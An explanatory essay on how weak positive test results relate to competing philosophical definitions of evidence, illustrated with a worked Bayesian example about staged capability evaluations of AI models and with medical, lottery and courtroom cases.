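# When weak evidence should trigger further testing: evidence as indicator, evidence as warrant, and staged capability evaluations

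## What a weak positive result is, and the two things "evidence" can mean

A weak positive is a test result that makes a hypothesis more probable than it was before, but still more likely false than true. Such results are common when people test for something rare, as doctors do when they screen healthy patients. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a weak positive counts as evidence at all. There is also a practical question of whether a result too weak to settle what to believe can still help decide what to do next, for instance by justifying a second, better test.

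Developers of AI models face that question in a fairly standard form. A capability test is a set of tasks that shows whether a model can do a particular thing, such as break into a computer network. A staged trigger is a condition that a developer sets in advance, often a score on a cheap first-stage test. When a model meets the condition, the developer runs a slower, more expensive full evaluation. Several AI companies include such triggers in their safety frameworks.

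### A test on a thousand models

Suppose that 2% of the models in some class have a dangerous capability. A first-stage test comes out positive for 90% of the models that have it, and also for 10% of the models that don't. (These are made-up numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.)

The 2% is the prior probability, which is the probability that a model from this class has the capability before anyone looks at its result. The 90% is the test's detection rate and the 10% is its false-alarm rate. In medicine, the prior is called the prevalence, the detection rate is called the sensitivity, and the share of unaffected cases that correctly test negative is called the specificity (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026, *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*). This test's specificity is also 90%. The developer wants to know the posterior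 probability, which is the probability that the model has the capability once the result is in.

Counting is the easiest way to find it. Out of 1,000 models, 20 have the capability. The test correctly flags 18 of them, but it also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 models that lack the capability.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability present | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Capability absent | 98 | 882 | 980 |
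| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

A developer whose model tests positive knows that the model is one of the 116 in the left-hand column. Of those, 18 (15.5%) have the capability. Of the 884 models that test negative, 2 (about 0.2%) have it.

Bayes' theorem is the same calculation in general form. Write H for the hypothesis that the capability is present, E for the positive result, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then:

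P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

With the numbers above, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The denominator adds the false alarms, 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, for a total of 0.116. Multiplying these values by 1,000 gives the counts in the table.

The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the test, the odds that a model has the capability are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. After a positive, they are 18 to 98, or 9 to 49. The positive multiplies the odds by nine. This factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true (90%) divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false (10%). A negative has a likelihood ratio of one ninth and lowers the odds to 1 to 441. The word "likelihood" can be confusing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls it an unfortunate choice that statisticians are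 now stuck with. It refers to how strongly the hypothesis predicts the result, not to how probable the result makes the hypothesis.

People interpret a single test better with counts than with odds. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025), 329 medical and psychology students were given a problem of this kind in both formats, and 36.2% solved it with counts against 21.6% with odds. For two positive tests in a row, odds worked better, with 10.6% correct against 4.9% with counts, because a second test needs only a second multiplication. If a model tested positive twice, on two tests with the same error rates, its odds would go from 9 to 49 up to 81 to 49, a probability of about 62%. This multiplication is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent among models with the capability, and also among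 models without it. A second test that repeats the flaw behind the first false alarm multiplies the odds by much less than nine.

### Why the result stays weak

Taking "the test catches 90% of dangerous models" to mean that a model with a positive result is 90% likely to be dangerous would overstate the danger nearly sixfold in the example. Trained people make this mistake too. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight medical problems with all the rates stated as percentages. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the participants answered incorrectly, and on average they were more confident in their wrong answers than lack of knowledge alone would explain. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students, though specialists and senior doctors did better than residents. The samples are small, but the finding fits decades of earlier work.

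The mistake ignores the prior. Hefter and colleagues repeat an illustration from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, about a rapid Covid-19 test with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. When 5 people in 10,000 have the virus, only 2.0% of positives are correct, but when 1,000 in 10,000 have it, 81.6% of positives from the same test are correct.

A positive result makes a hypothesis more likely true than false only if the test's likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the hypothesis. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works this out for the tools that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial. At a prior of 10%, the odds against are 9 to 1, so a test with a ratio of 9 gives positives that are right half the time. At a prior of 2%, the odds are 49 to 1, and the same accuracy requires a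 ratio of 49. The test in the running example, with its ratio of 9, falls far short of 49, as do the court tools, whose ratios Pollanen puts at roughly 2 to 6.

Detecting more of the dangerous models would barely raise the posterior, because false alarms keep it low. If the detection rate rose to 100%, the table would show 20 true positives and 98 false alarms, and the posterior would be only 17%. With detection still at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to about 1.8% for the posterior to reach 50%. Rescaling the scores would not help either, since Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut-off unchanged. A developer can move the cut-off, but a stricter one usually produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases, which may be a bad trade for a first-stage test.

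So the positive result multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by nine, but the model still probably lacks it. Whether the result is evidence of the capability depends on the definition of evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* gives two definitions in terms of probability. If evidence is whatever raises the probability of a hypothesis, the result is evidence, because it raises the probability from 2% to 15.5%. If evidence has to make the hypothesis highly probable, the result isn't evidence. It also fails the philosopher Peter Achinstein's requirement that evidence leave a hypothesis more probable than not.

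Deciding which positives to follow up is no easier. If a developer runs a full evaluation after every positive, 98 of the 116 evaluations will be of models that aren't dangerous. But a developer that follows up only results it can believe will follow up none of them, and will miss all 20 dangerous models, including the 18 that tested positive.

### A sign and a warrant

In *A Pragmatist Theory of Evidence*, the philosopher of science Julian Reiss (2015) distinguishes two meanings of "evidence", which he calls "support" and "warrant". Support for a hypothesis is a mark, sign or symptom of its truth. A correlation between two variables, for example, supports the hypothesis that one causes the other. A warrant is a reason to infer that the hypothesis is true. The same correlation might be part of a warrant if it came from a well-designed randomized trial with balanced groups and very careful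 measurement and coding. Reiss takes the idea of supporting evidence from a 1958 article by Nicholas Rescher and credits the distinction to Wesley Salmon.

Reiss takes his illustration from television murder mysteries. A detective asks someone connected to the victim for an alibi. The person takes offence and asks whether the detective thinks they did it. The detective replies that he doesn't believe anything and is only collecting facts. If the person turns out to have no alibi, that supports the hypothesis that they are the murderer, and the detective can record it as support without having made up his mind about anything. For Reiss, collecting facts and making up one's mind are separate activities, even when they happen at the same time, and finding support for a hypothesis is part of collecting facts.

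Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance* (1975), found the same double meaning in the word "confirmed", following Rudolf Carnap. To say that experiments have confirmed the special theory of relativity may mean that the theory is now close to certain, or only that a particular observation has left it better founded than it was. Each can be true without the other. Successive observations might each raise a hypothesis's probability without ever taking it past a quarter, and a hypothesis that is already nearly certain can stay so after an observation that adds nothing. Salmon also notes that a single observation can raise the probability of several hypotheses that exclude one another, although at most one of them can be highly probable. For example, a positive result on a capability test makes it more probable that the model has the capability, and also more probable that it lacks the capability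 but was trained on the test questions.

Indicator evidence for a hypothesis is a fact that is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Warranting evidence is good enough to justify believing or inferring the hypothesis. The positive result in the running example is indicator evidence, since a model with the capability is nine times as likely to produce it as a model without it.

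The positive result does not seem to be warranting evidence. Reiss (2014), in *What's Wrong With Our Theories of Evidence?*, discusses a very similar case. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of people without the disease. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 2%. Reiss concludes that the result supports the hypothesis but is not a good reason to infer it. The posterior of 15.5% is higher, but it is hard to see why the verdict should change when the hypothesis is still false more than five times out of six.

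Reiss denies that support is the same as raising a hypothesis's probability, and that warrant is the same as high probability. A random person's presence near the scene of a crime raises the probability that they did it, but in his view does not support the hypothesis that they did. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about whether one variable causes another might set the probability at one half, and merely discovering a correlation would then push it above that. Reiss thinks a correlation alone is still a poor reason to infer a cause. The crime scene example is in slight tension with his description of the detective, who may ask for an alibi precisely because the person was there. If so, a fact can prompt an investigator to question someone without even supporting the hypothesis that they did it.

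Reiss defines support as a pattern in the data that we are entitled to expect if the hypothesis is true, but his definition doesn't compare this with what we should expect if the hypothesis is false. If a test came out positive for 90% of models with a capability and 90% of models without it, a positive result would fit his definition. Yet its likelihood ratio would be 1, so it wouldn't change the odds that the model has the capability. Reiss deals with rival explanations separately, by asking for further facts that are incompatible with them, and he ties warrant to how many of them have been ruled out. This is roughly what a full evaluation is for. After a first-stage positive, the evaluators want to know whether leaked questions or a faulty scoring script could have produced the score, and each such explanation they rule out brings the result closer to being a warrant.

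The other difficulty is Reiss's claim that support has nothing to do with belief and is not even a weak reason to infer the hypothesis. This seems too strong if belief comes in degrees. Someone who knows the error rates and sees the positive result but keeps their estimate at 2% has miscalculated. Reiss would not be much troubled by this objection, since he doubts that sharp probabilities realistically model how scientists reason about evidence. His claim is also defensible if "belief" means making up one's mind, because the positive result should raise the developer's estimate but does not entitle the developer to announce that the model is dangerous.

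The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) draws a similar distinction. It describes several jobs that people give to evidence: justifying beliefs, being what rational thinkers respond to, pointing to the truth as a sign or symptom does, and acting as a neutral arbiter between rival theories. It is far from obvious that any one thing could do all of this. The term "indicator evidence" comes from this entry, which uses it more strictly, for reliable signs, and contrasts it with "normative evidence", the kind that makes a belief more reasonable. Its example is Koplik spots, a symptom of measles. The spots indicated measles before doctors discovered the connection, but a person who sees them without knowing of the connection would be unreasonable to become more confident that the patient has measles. A developer that has never measured its test's false-alarm rate is in a milder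 version of the same position. The positive result may be a good sign, but the developer can't tell how much weight to give it. The entry's list of jobs does not include helping to decide where to look next, which is how the detective uses his facts.

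## The view that evidence must make a hypothesis more likely than not

Peter Achinstein has argued since the 1970s that a fact can raise the probability of a hypothesis without being evidence for it. In *Why Philosophical Theories of Evidence Are (and Ought To Be) Ignored by Scientists* (2000), he argues that the standard philosophical concepts of evidence are too weak to give scientists the good reason to believe a hypothesis that they want. *The Book of Evidence* (2001) sets out his alternative. Huang (2019), in *A Tool-Based View of Theories of Evidence*, describes the book as a reply to a dean of science who thinks a theory of evidence should help settle scientists' disputes about whether their data are good enough.

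### From good reasons to one half

Achinstein starts from the idea that people want evidence for a hypothesis because it gives them a good reason to believe it. He adds, in a passage that Zarri quotes in *Should Scientists Ignore Philosophical Theories of Evidence?*, that the reason need not be conclusive or the best possible one. In 2013 he turned this idea into two "Principles of Reasonable Belief", which Logins (2020) discusses in *Is an increase in probability always an increase in evidential support?* The first is that evidence for a hypothesis H is always a good reason to believe H. The second is that a good reason to believe H cannot also be a good reason to believe something incompatible with H.

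The threshold of one half comes from the second principle. Suppose a probability above 40% were enough for a good reason. A fact that left H at 45% and not-H at 55% would then be a good reason to believe both. Any threshold below one half allows cases like this. If the probability has to exceed one half, two incompatible hypotheses can never both qualify, because their probabilities would add up to more than 1. One half is therefore the lowest threshold consistent with the second principle. A fair coin gives no good reason to believe in either heads or tails, because each has a probability of exactly one half.

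This argument doesn't show that a probability above one half is enough, and Achinstein treats it only as a necessary condition. The second principle also compares hypotheses only two at a time, so it doesn't rule out larger sets of hypotheses that can't all be true. In a fair lottery with three tickets and one winner, each ticket has a two-thirds chance of losing. "This ticket will lose" is therefore more likely than not for every ticket, although they can't all lose.

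The second principle is hard to fault as a rule about what to believe, but it fits signs much less well. Reiss holds that a correlation can be a sign that one variable causes another and also a sign of selection bias, meaning that the groups in the study differed from the start. Huang suggests that Reiss and Achinstein could partly agree, since both might accept the correlation as evidence of something other than coincidence. But Achinstein would not count it as evidence for each of the rival explanations. Their underlying disagreement is over his first principle, which makes providing a reason for belief part of the meaning of "evidence".

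### Potential evidence and the explanatory connection

Achinstein's basic concept is potential evidence. In Huang's statement of the definition, E is potential evidence for H, given background information B, if and only if:

- the probability of an explanatory connection between the two, given E and B, is greater than one half;
- E and B are true; and
- E does not entail H.

The last condition excludes facts that already contain the hypothesis. The fact that someone is a female student is not evidence that she is a student, because it is, in Achinstein's phrase, "too good to be evidence". The probabilities are objective, so they don't depend on what anyone believes.

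An explanatory connection between H and E can take three forms. H may correctly explain E, as when smoking's tendency to cause lung cancer explains why the two go together. E may correctly explain H, as when a man's lack of a heartbeat explains his death. Or another hypothesis may explain both. If a coin lands heads 100 times in a row, a heavy bias in the coin would explain both the run and heads on the next toss.

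A false hypothesis can't correctly explain anything, and nothing can correctly explain why it is true. The connection therefore exists only if H is true, which gives a simple formula:

P(connection | E and B) = P(connection | H, E and B) × P(H | E and B)

Neither factor on the right can be greater than 1, so the product can exceed one half only if the probability of H does too. Often H must be more probable than that. For example, if there is an 80% chance that H and E are connected when H is true, H must be more than 62.5% probable.

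Achinstein has three other concepts of evidence. Veridical evidence is potential evidence for a hypothesis that is in fact true and has an explanatory connection with the evidence. Epistemic-situation evidence is whatever anyone with a given body of information would be justified in taking to be veridical evidence. Subjective evidence is whatever a particular person or community believes to be veridical evidence. Newman (2012), in *Thinking about Achinstein's philosophy of science*, retells a case that separates potential from veridical evidence. Sam has spots on his belly, and on Monday his doctor takes them as evidence of measles. On Friday a test shows that Sam has a rare virus that occasionally produces the same spots. The spots were potential evidence of measles, since they usually indicate it, but not veridical evidence, because Sam didn't have measles.

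Achinstein thinks scientists seek veridical evidence. Newman calls this premature, since a scientist often can't know whether a piece of evidence is veridical. Their disagreement doesn't affect how a weak positive is classified. A weak positive by definition leaves the probability of its hypothesis below one half, so it isn't potential evidence, and it can't be veridical evidence either, because veridical evidence must meet all the conditions for potential evidence.

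### Why high probability is not enough

Achinstein's definition includes the explanatory condition because a hypothesis can be highly probable for reasons that have nothing to do with the supposed evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, a man who has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills for a year and has not become pregnant. Given that he took the pills, the probability that he isn't pregnant is as high as it can be, but his taking them is not evidence that he isn't pregnant. Achinstein's definition excludes it because taking the pills plays no part in explaining why he isn't pregnant.

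The fact that Jones's wife takes the pills can be evidence that she won't become pregnant, even if she is infertile and the pills make no difference, because the connection only has to be probable. This seems right, at least as long as the background information doesn't include her infertility.

Jones's pills don't raise the probability that he isn't pregnant, which was already 1. A definition of evidence that required both a high probability and an increase would therefore exclude them without any theory of explanation, so his case doesn't prove that the definition must mention explanation. Achinstein rejects this simpler definition because he thinks evidence sometimes leaves a probability unchanged or even lowers it. His examples are a second newspaper that repeats the first one's report and a second medicine that blocks the first.

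Huang describes one of Achinstein's medical examples, which better illustrates what explanation adds. In a study of 1,000 patients who took a new drug, 950 got relief from their symptoms. This looks like strong evidence that a patient called Hilary will get relief after she takes the drug. But in a companion study of 1,000 similar patients who did not take it, 990 got relief, and faster. Hilary will still very probably get better, but the drug probably won't be the reason. For Achinstein, the first study is therefore not good evidence for her recovery, and researchers could discover this only by collecting more data, not by calculating from the first study alone. He concludes that whether one fact is evidence for another is usually an empirical question.

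### Lottery tickets, lifts and swimming pools

Achinstein also describes cases in which something raises the probability of a hypothesis but, he thinks, is not evidence for it. Buying one ticket in a million-ticket lottery raises the buyer's probability of winning from zero to one in a million. If raising the probability were enough, the purchase would be evidence that the buyer will win, but Achinstein holds that it provides not even a tiny reason to believe this. Similarly, riding in a lift raises the probability of injury in a lift accident from zero to about one in six million, and an Olympic swimmer who gets into the pool for training becomes more likely to drown. In the lift case, he insists that what matters is the low resulting probability, not the small size of the increase.

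Logins quotes another lottery case, in which the probability increases much more. John has bought 100 of 1,000 tickets and Bill has bought one. On Tuesday someone destroys every ticket except theirs, and on Wednesday the winner is drawn from the 101 that remain. Bill's probability of winning rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 101. Achinstein finds it much more plausible to call the destruction of the tickets evidence that John won, and not evidence that Bill did.

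This is Achinstein's most useful case for thinking about test results, because the increase in odds is about as large as in the running example. Bill's odds rise almost tenfold, and the first-stage positive raises the odds of a dangerous capability ninefold. So anyone who shares Achinstein's reaction to Bill has some reason to say the same about the flagged model.

But someone who thinks that evidence only has to raise a hypothesis's probability can read the example differently. Destroying the tickets multiplied both men's probabilities of winning by the same factor, about 9.9, so John was 100 times as likely to win as Bill on Wednesday, just as he had been on Monday. John is favoured over Bill because he bought more tickets, which everyone knew before the other tickets were destroyed. On this reading, Tuesday's event is evidence for each man against the other ticket holders, but not for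 either man against the other.

People's reactions to these cases may also be affected by the fact that buying a ticket, stepping into a lift and getting into a pool are all preconditions of the outcome, not traces it leaves behind. Suppose instead that after the million-ticket draw someone leaks a genuine list of ten ticket numbers, one of which has won, and the buyer's number is on it. Her probability of having won is now 10%, still far below one half. Many people would call the list some evidence that she had won, though a poor reason to believe it. A positive result on a capability test is more like the leaked list than the ticket purchase, since having the capability is one cause of positive results. Achinstein's examples are therefore persuasive about belief, but they don't settle whether a sign has to raise a hypothesis's probability above one half to count as evidence.

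### The coin that seems to support both sides

Achinstein's other objection is that raising the probability is too easy, because one fact can do it for hypotheses that exclude each other. Aaron Kenna (2011) discusses a coin-toss version in a paper that won the Florida Philosophical Association's undergraduate prize. Before any toss, the probability that John will see heads is zero, and so is the probability that he will see tails. The news that he is tossing a fair coin raises each to one half. If tails is the negation of heads, the news is evidence for both a hypothesis and its negation, which seems absurd.

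Kenna replies that the objection changes the set of alternatives halfway through. He imagines someone in front of a blank screen that will show either a coin toss or the roll of a die. The viewer gives each of the eight possible outcomes a probability of 0.125. When the viewer learns that the screen will show a coin toss, the probability of heads rises to 0.5. The negation of heads here includes all six faces of the die as well as tails, and the news favours heads over that whole set but not over tails alone. To favour heads over tails, the viewer would need some other fact, such as how fast the coin is moving.

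Kenna is right about negations, and there is a simpler reason. The probabilities of H and not-H add up to 1, so a fact that raises one must lower the other. Heads and tails could not both have started at probability zero if one were the negation of the other. So if evidence is defined as an increase in probability, no fact can be evidence for both a hypothesis and its negation.

He goes too far, though, when he concludes that the news does not confirm both heads and tails. On his own numbers, the probability of tails also rises from 0.125 to 0.5. Heads and tails still cannot both occur, so Achinstein can fairly say that his opponents allow one fact to be evidence for two incompatible hypotheses. It is less clear that this should embarrass them. A detective who learns that the thief had a key has reason to suspect everyone with a key, even if only one of them did it. The detective can reasonably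 list them all as suspects, though it would be a mistake to believe that each of them did it.

### "Some evidence" and "good evidence"

Kenna proposes more broadly that Achinstein has defined good evidence and mistaken it for evidence in general. On this view, evidence only has to make a hypothesis more probable than it was, while good evidence has to make it probable enough to believe. The lottery ticket is some evidence of a win, but not good evidence. Kenna thinks calling it evidence sounds wrong only because people take that to mean good evidence.

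He supports the distinction with cases from science. Evidence for a theory often builds up gradually, first providing some reason to believe it and only later a good one. An anomaly can reduce scientists' confidence in a theory without overturning it, as the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit did with Newton's theory of gravity. Exploratory studies in the social sciences suggest where to look next and help funders decide how to spend their money, even though they often can't confirm or refute anything. Leplin, reviewing the essay collection *Philosophy of Science Matters* (2011), makes a related objection from history. Darwin thought that the facts of classification were real but inconclusive evidence for branching evolution, and Leplin argues that Achinstein cannot allow for evidence of that kind, because he counts something as evidence only if it already justifies belief.

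These cases are stronger than Kenna's attempt to prove that the lottery ticket must be evidence. He argues that every statement is evidence for a hypothesis, evidence against it, or neutral. In his view, buying a ticket is clearly not evidence against a win, and it isn't neutral either, since it affects the buyer's chances in a way that the origin of Chianti doesn't. He concludes that it is evidence for a win. Kenna doubts that there is a fourth category, but Achinstein can reply that it consists of facts that raise a hypothesis's probability but leave it too low to give anyone a reason to believe the hypothesis. Such facts are relevant to the hypothesis without being evidence for or against it.

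Achinstein also answers philosophers such as Carnap and Salmon, who think that "evidence" has one sense for an increase in probability and another for a high probability. Salaries can rise and can be high, he points out, but nobody concludes that "salary" has an "increase-in-salary" sense. Logins agrees that the word "evidence" isn't ambiguous. But Achinstein also claims that nothing can increase the evidence for a hypothesis that has none, and that a hypothesis has no support until its probability passes some threshold. On this account, the destruction of the other tickets doesn't even increase the support for Bill's having won.

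Logins rejects that further step, using linguists' work on adjectives that come in degrees. A hypothesis can become more supported without being supported, just as a child can grow taller without being tall. This seems the best available compromise for a weak positive result, which increases support for the hypothesis that the model is dangerous but is not, in Achinstein's sense, evidence for it. Kenna's distinction has nearly the same practical effect, except that he would keep the word "evidence" for the mere increase in support.

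### Forty-nine to one

At the running example's prior of 2%, a result needs a likelihood ratio above 49 to make the capability more likely than not. The first-stage positive has a ratio of only 9, which raises the probability to 15.5%, so by Achinstein's standard it is not evidence of the capability. His explanatory condition doesn't change this, because multiplying 15.5% by the probability of an explanatory connection cannot increase it.

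The standard has stranger consequences when there is more than one result. Suppose the model tests positive twice, with independent errors, which raises the probability that it has the capability to 62%. After the first positive, the odds against the capability are 49 to 9, so the second needs a likelihood ratio of just over 5.4 to raise the probability above one half, and its ratio is nine. Given the first result, the second can therefore count as evidence, although the first did not. If the tests had come in the other order, the verdicts would have swapped. The second result must also meet the explanatory condition, which at 62% requires at least an 80% chance that the capability, if present, is connected with that result. A model might have the capability but get its score from leaked test questions.

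On this view, a negative result is evidence that the model lacks the capability, but a positive result is not evidence that the model has it. By the likelihood ratio, the two results are equally informative, but a negative shifts the odds towards absence, which was already 98% probable. Lacking the capability is also a good explanation for failing the test. At this prior, a single run of the test can never produce evidence of danger, even when the model is one of the 20 dangerous ones.

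Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, raises this kind of objection against Achinstein in *Comedy Hour at the Bayesian (Epistemology) Retreat* (2012). She describes a student, Isaac, who gets very high scores on a set of college readiness tests. Students who are ready almost always score this well, and students who are not ready do so 5% of the time. But Isaac comes from Fewready Town, where only 1 student in 1,000 is ready, so the probability that he is ready is still only about 2%. Achinstein would deny that the scores are evidence of Isaac's readiness. Mayo objects that the chance of finding evidence of readiness is then low or zero even if Isaac is ready, and that the same scores would count as evidence if he came from a town where most students are ready.

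Mayo prefers to ask how severely a test has probed a hypothesis, which depends on how unlikely such a good result would be if the hypothesis were false. Achinstein replies that passing a severe test is not a good enough reason to believe a hypothesis that remains improbable. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, argues that this reply rests on largely undefended assumptions about what people care about when they evaluate hypotheses. That criticism seems fair. Achinstein is right to use the 2% when deciding whether to believe that Isaac is ready, but it is odd for what the test shows about Isaac to depend on which town he comes from.

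Mayo also denies that a town's rate is automatically the probability for a particular student. The same doubt applies to AI models, because a developer's newest model is not a random draw from a class. If it is larger and better trained than most of the others, a prior of 2% (odds of 49 to 1 against) may be much too low. At a prior of 20%, the odds against are only 4 to 1, and the same positive result would raise the probability to about 69%.

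### Is the positive evidence that the model is safe?

The positive result lowers the probability that the model lacks the capability from 98% to 84.5%, which is still well above one half. If a result were evidence for every hypothesis that is highly probable given that result, the positive result would be evidence that the model lacks the capability, even though it made that less likely.

Achinstein's explanatory condition normally prevents this. Lacking a capability doesn't explain why a model passed a test of it, and the pass doesn't explain the lack. A false alarm usually has another explanation, such as a faulty scoring script, which has no bearing on whether the model has the capability. So the positive result is usually not evidence of either the capability or its absence.

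There is a far-fetched exception. A developer might have drilled a model on leaked test questions instead of giving it the broader training that would have taught it the skill. That decision would explain both the high score and the missing capability, which is a connection of the third kind. If more than half of the 116 flagged models had such a connection, which means at least 59 of the 98 false alarms, a positive would be potential evidence of absence by the letter of Achinstein's definition. The definition therefore gives the sensible result only because of how false alarms usually come about. Requiring evidence to raise the probability of a hypothesis would exclude the case whatever the cause of the false alarms.

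### What Achinstein leaves open

Achinstein's definition concerns what the word "evidence" means. Newman stresses that it isn't a method for finding evidence, and that many critics have faulted it for failing to do something Achinstein never meant it to do. It also isn't a rule about which tests to run. Huang finds that Achinstein covers how far a fact supports a hypothesis and when people are justified in accepting one, but leaves out how a fact can guide further investigation.

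Huang illustrates the omission with a man whose liver function test comes back abnormal. The result raises the probability of liver cancer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but other conditions, such as cirrhosis, are more plausible causes. By Achinstein's standard, the man's doctor has no evidence of cancer but can still order a scan to find out what is wrong. This is consistent, and Achinstein himself separates reasons for pursuing a theory from reasons for believing it. A doctor who accepts his definition needs a reason for the scan other than evidence that the patient has cancer.

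## The view that evidence need only raise the probability

On the incremental view, also called positive relevance, the doctor with the abnormal liver test has evidence of cancer because the result made cancer ten times as probable. Evidence only has to raise the probability of a hypothesis, so the result counts even though the patient almost certainly has something else. The view is popular with Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them with Bayes' theorem. Kronz (1992), in *Carnap and Achinstein on evidence*, defended the view against Achinstein's examples and argued that it comes closer than potential evidence to what scientists mean by "evidence".

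Stated formally, E is evidence for H if and only if:

P(H | E) > P(H)

If E lowers the probability of H, it is evidence against H. If it leaves the probability where it was, it is neutral.

### Why a rise in probability means a likelihood ratio above one

A fact is indicator evidence for a hypothesis if its likelihood ratio is above one. This definition doesn't mention the probability of the hypothesis, but exactly the same facts count as evidence under the incremental view.

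To prove this, assume that H is neither certain nor impossible to begin with, and that E has some chance of happening. Bayes' theorem can then take this form:

P(H | E) ÷ P(H) = P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

The left side is greater than 1 exactly when E raises the probability of H. The right side is greater than 1 exactly when P(E | H) is greater than P(E). And P(E) is a weighted average:

P(E) = P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)

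Both weights are positive and add up to 1, so the average lies between P(E | H) and P(E | not-H). It is lower than P(E | H) exactly when P(E | not-H) is lower than P(E | H), meaning the likelihood ratio is above one. Every step works in both directions, so the two conditions are equivalent. In the running example, 11.6% of all models test positive, which is between the 10% for models without the capability and the 90% for models with it.

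The condition no longer depends on the prior. If a test's error rates stay the same, a positive result is evidence whether the prior is 2% or 20%. The test scores of Isaac, the student from Fewready Town, are therefore evidence that he is ready for college wherever he comes from, as Mayo wanted.

It also follows that a test can't provide evidence for a hypothesis unless it could have provided evidence against it. The prior is the average of the probabilities after a positive result and after a negative one, weighted by how often each result occurs, so if one is above the prior, the other has to be below it. In the example of the thousand models, the 18 dangerous models that test positive and the 2 that test negative add up to the original 20.

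### Firmness and increase in firmness

In the 1962 edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Carnap calls the two meanings of "confirmed" firmness (how probable a hypothesis is) and increase in firmness (how much new evidence has raised that probability). Eagle (2023) calls them overall support and incremental support in *Probability and Inductive Logic*. Achinstein's threshold of one half applies to firmness, while the incremental view concerns only the increase.

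Even people who know the distinction lose track of it. Salmon recounts that Carnap admitted to mixing the two senses of "confirms" in his own first edition. Karl Popper had noticed the confusion but then made the same mistake in an example about a die. Learning that the next throw will be even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of not throwing a six from 5/6 to 2/3. The news therefore confirms a six and disconfirms its negation, yet the negation is still twice as probable. Popper took this for a contradiction in Carnap's theory, but it is one only if "confirms" means "makes highly probable" in one half of the sentence and "makes more probable" in the other. The first-stage positive likewise confirms a capability that the model probably still lacks.

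Salmon makes a similar point about a rule Carl Hempel proposed in 1945, that one observation can't confirm hypotheses that are incompatible with each other. The rule holds for firmness but not for increase in firmness. It closely resembles the second of Achinstein's principles of reasonable belief.

There may be more than two senses of evidence to distinguish. Fennell and Cartwright (2009), in *Does Roush show that evidence should be probable?*, find three in a book by the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, which they call relevance, leveraging and grounds for knowledge. The incremental view is about relevance, and grounds for knowledge are closer to a warrant.

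Carnap spent most of his book on firmness, meaning how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, and hoped to derive from it how confident a person with given evidence should be. Fitelson's *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* gives up that hope and tries to connect evidential support with increase in firmness instead. In his example, someone learns that a card drawn from an ordinary deck is a ten or a jack, which raises the probability that it is a face card from 3/13 to 1/2. Fitelson holds that this person knows the information supports the hypothesis, provided they also know that the usual model of random draws is correct for this deck. Achinstein would say that this is not yet evidence, because he requires a probability above 1/2. Fitelson's condition matters for capability tests, because a likelihood ratio of nine is informative only if the error rates used to calculate it are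 correct for the model being tested.

### Two newspapers and two medicines

Achinstein uses his lottery ticket and lift examples to argue that raising a hypothesis's probability isn't enough to make something evidence for it. He uses two other cases to argue that it isn't necessary either.

In one of them, the *New York Times* reports that Bill Clinton owns all but one of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery. The *Washington Post* then reports the same thing. Achinstein sets the probability that Clinton will win at 999/1000 after the first report and leaves it there after the second. The *Post* report doesn't raise the probability, but he thinks it is obviously strong evidence that Clinton will win.

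In the other case, David takes a medicine at 10:00 that relieves his symptoms within two hours 95% of the time. At 10:15 he takes a second medicine, which works 90% of the time and has fewer side effects, but completely blocks the first. His probability of relief by noon falls from 95% to 90%. Achinstein still counts the fact that David took the second medicine as strong evidence that he will get relief.

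Roush (2004), in *Positive Relevance Defended*, argues that neither case works. The newspaper case depends on a false assumption. Clinton's probability of winning can be 999/1000 after the first report only if it is certain that he owns the tickets. The newspaper prints corrections, so its reports are sometimes wrong and can't make this certain. Suppose that the *Times* report makes it 95% probable that he owns the tickets, and that he has none if the report is wrong. He then has about a 94.9% chance of winning. If an independent report in the *Post* raises the 95% to 99%, his chance of winning rises to about 98.9%, so the second report does count as evidence on the incremental view.

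Roush gets the same result from likelihoods. Suppose someone has read the *Times* and then learns that Clinton lost. A man with 999 tickets almost never loses, so the loss makes the *Times* report doubtful and a matching report in the *Post* less likely. With the numbers above, the probability that he owned the tickets would drop from 95% to about 2%. The *Post* report is therefore more likely if he wins than if he loses. This fails only if the *Post* always copies the *Times*, in which case it no longer seems strange that the second report adds nothing.

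Roush accepts the numbers in the medicine case but not what Achinstein concludes from them. She agrees that David's having taken both medicines is evidence that he will recover, but it also raises the probability of recovery, compared with his having taken neither. Achinstein's argument needs the second medicine to be further evidence for someone who already knows about the first. Roush imagines telling a worried friend that there is new evidence that David will recover, because he has taken the second medicine. The friend would be slightly less confident than before, and annoyed at having been misled.

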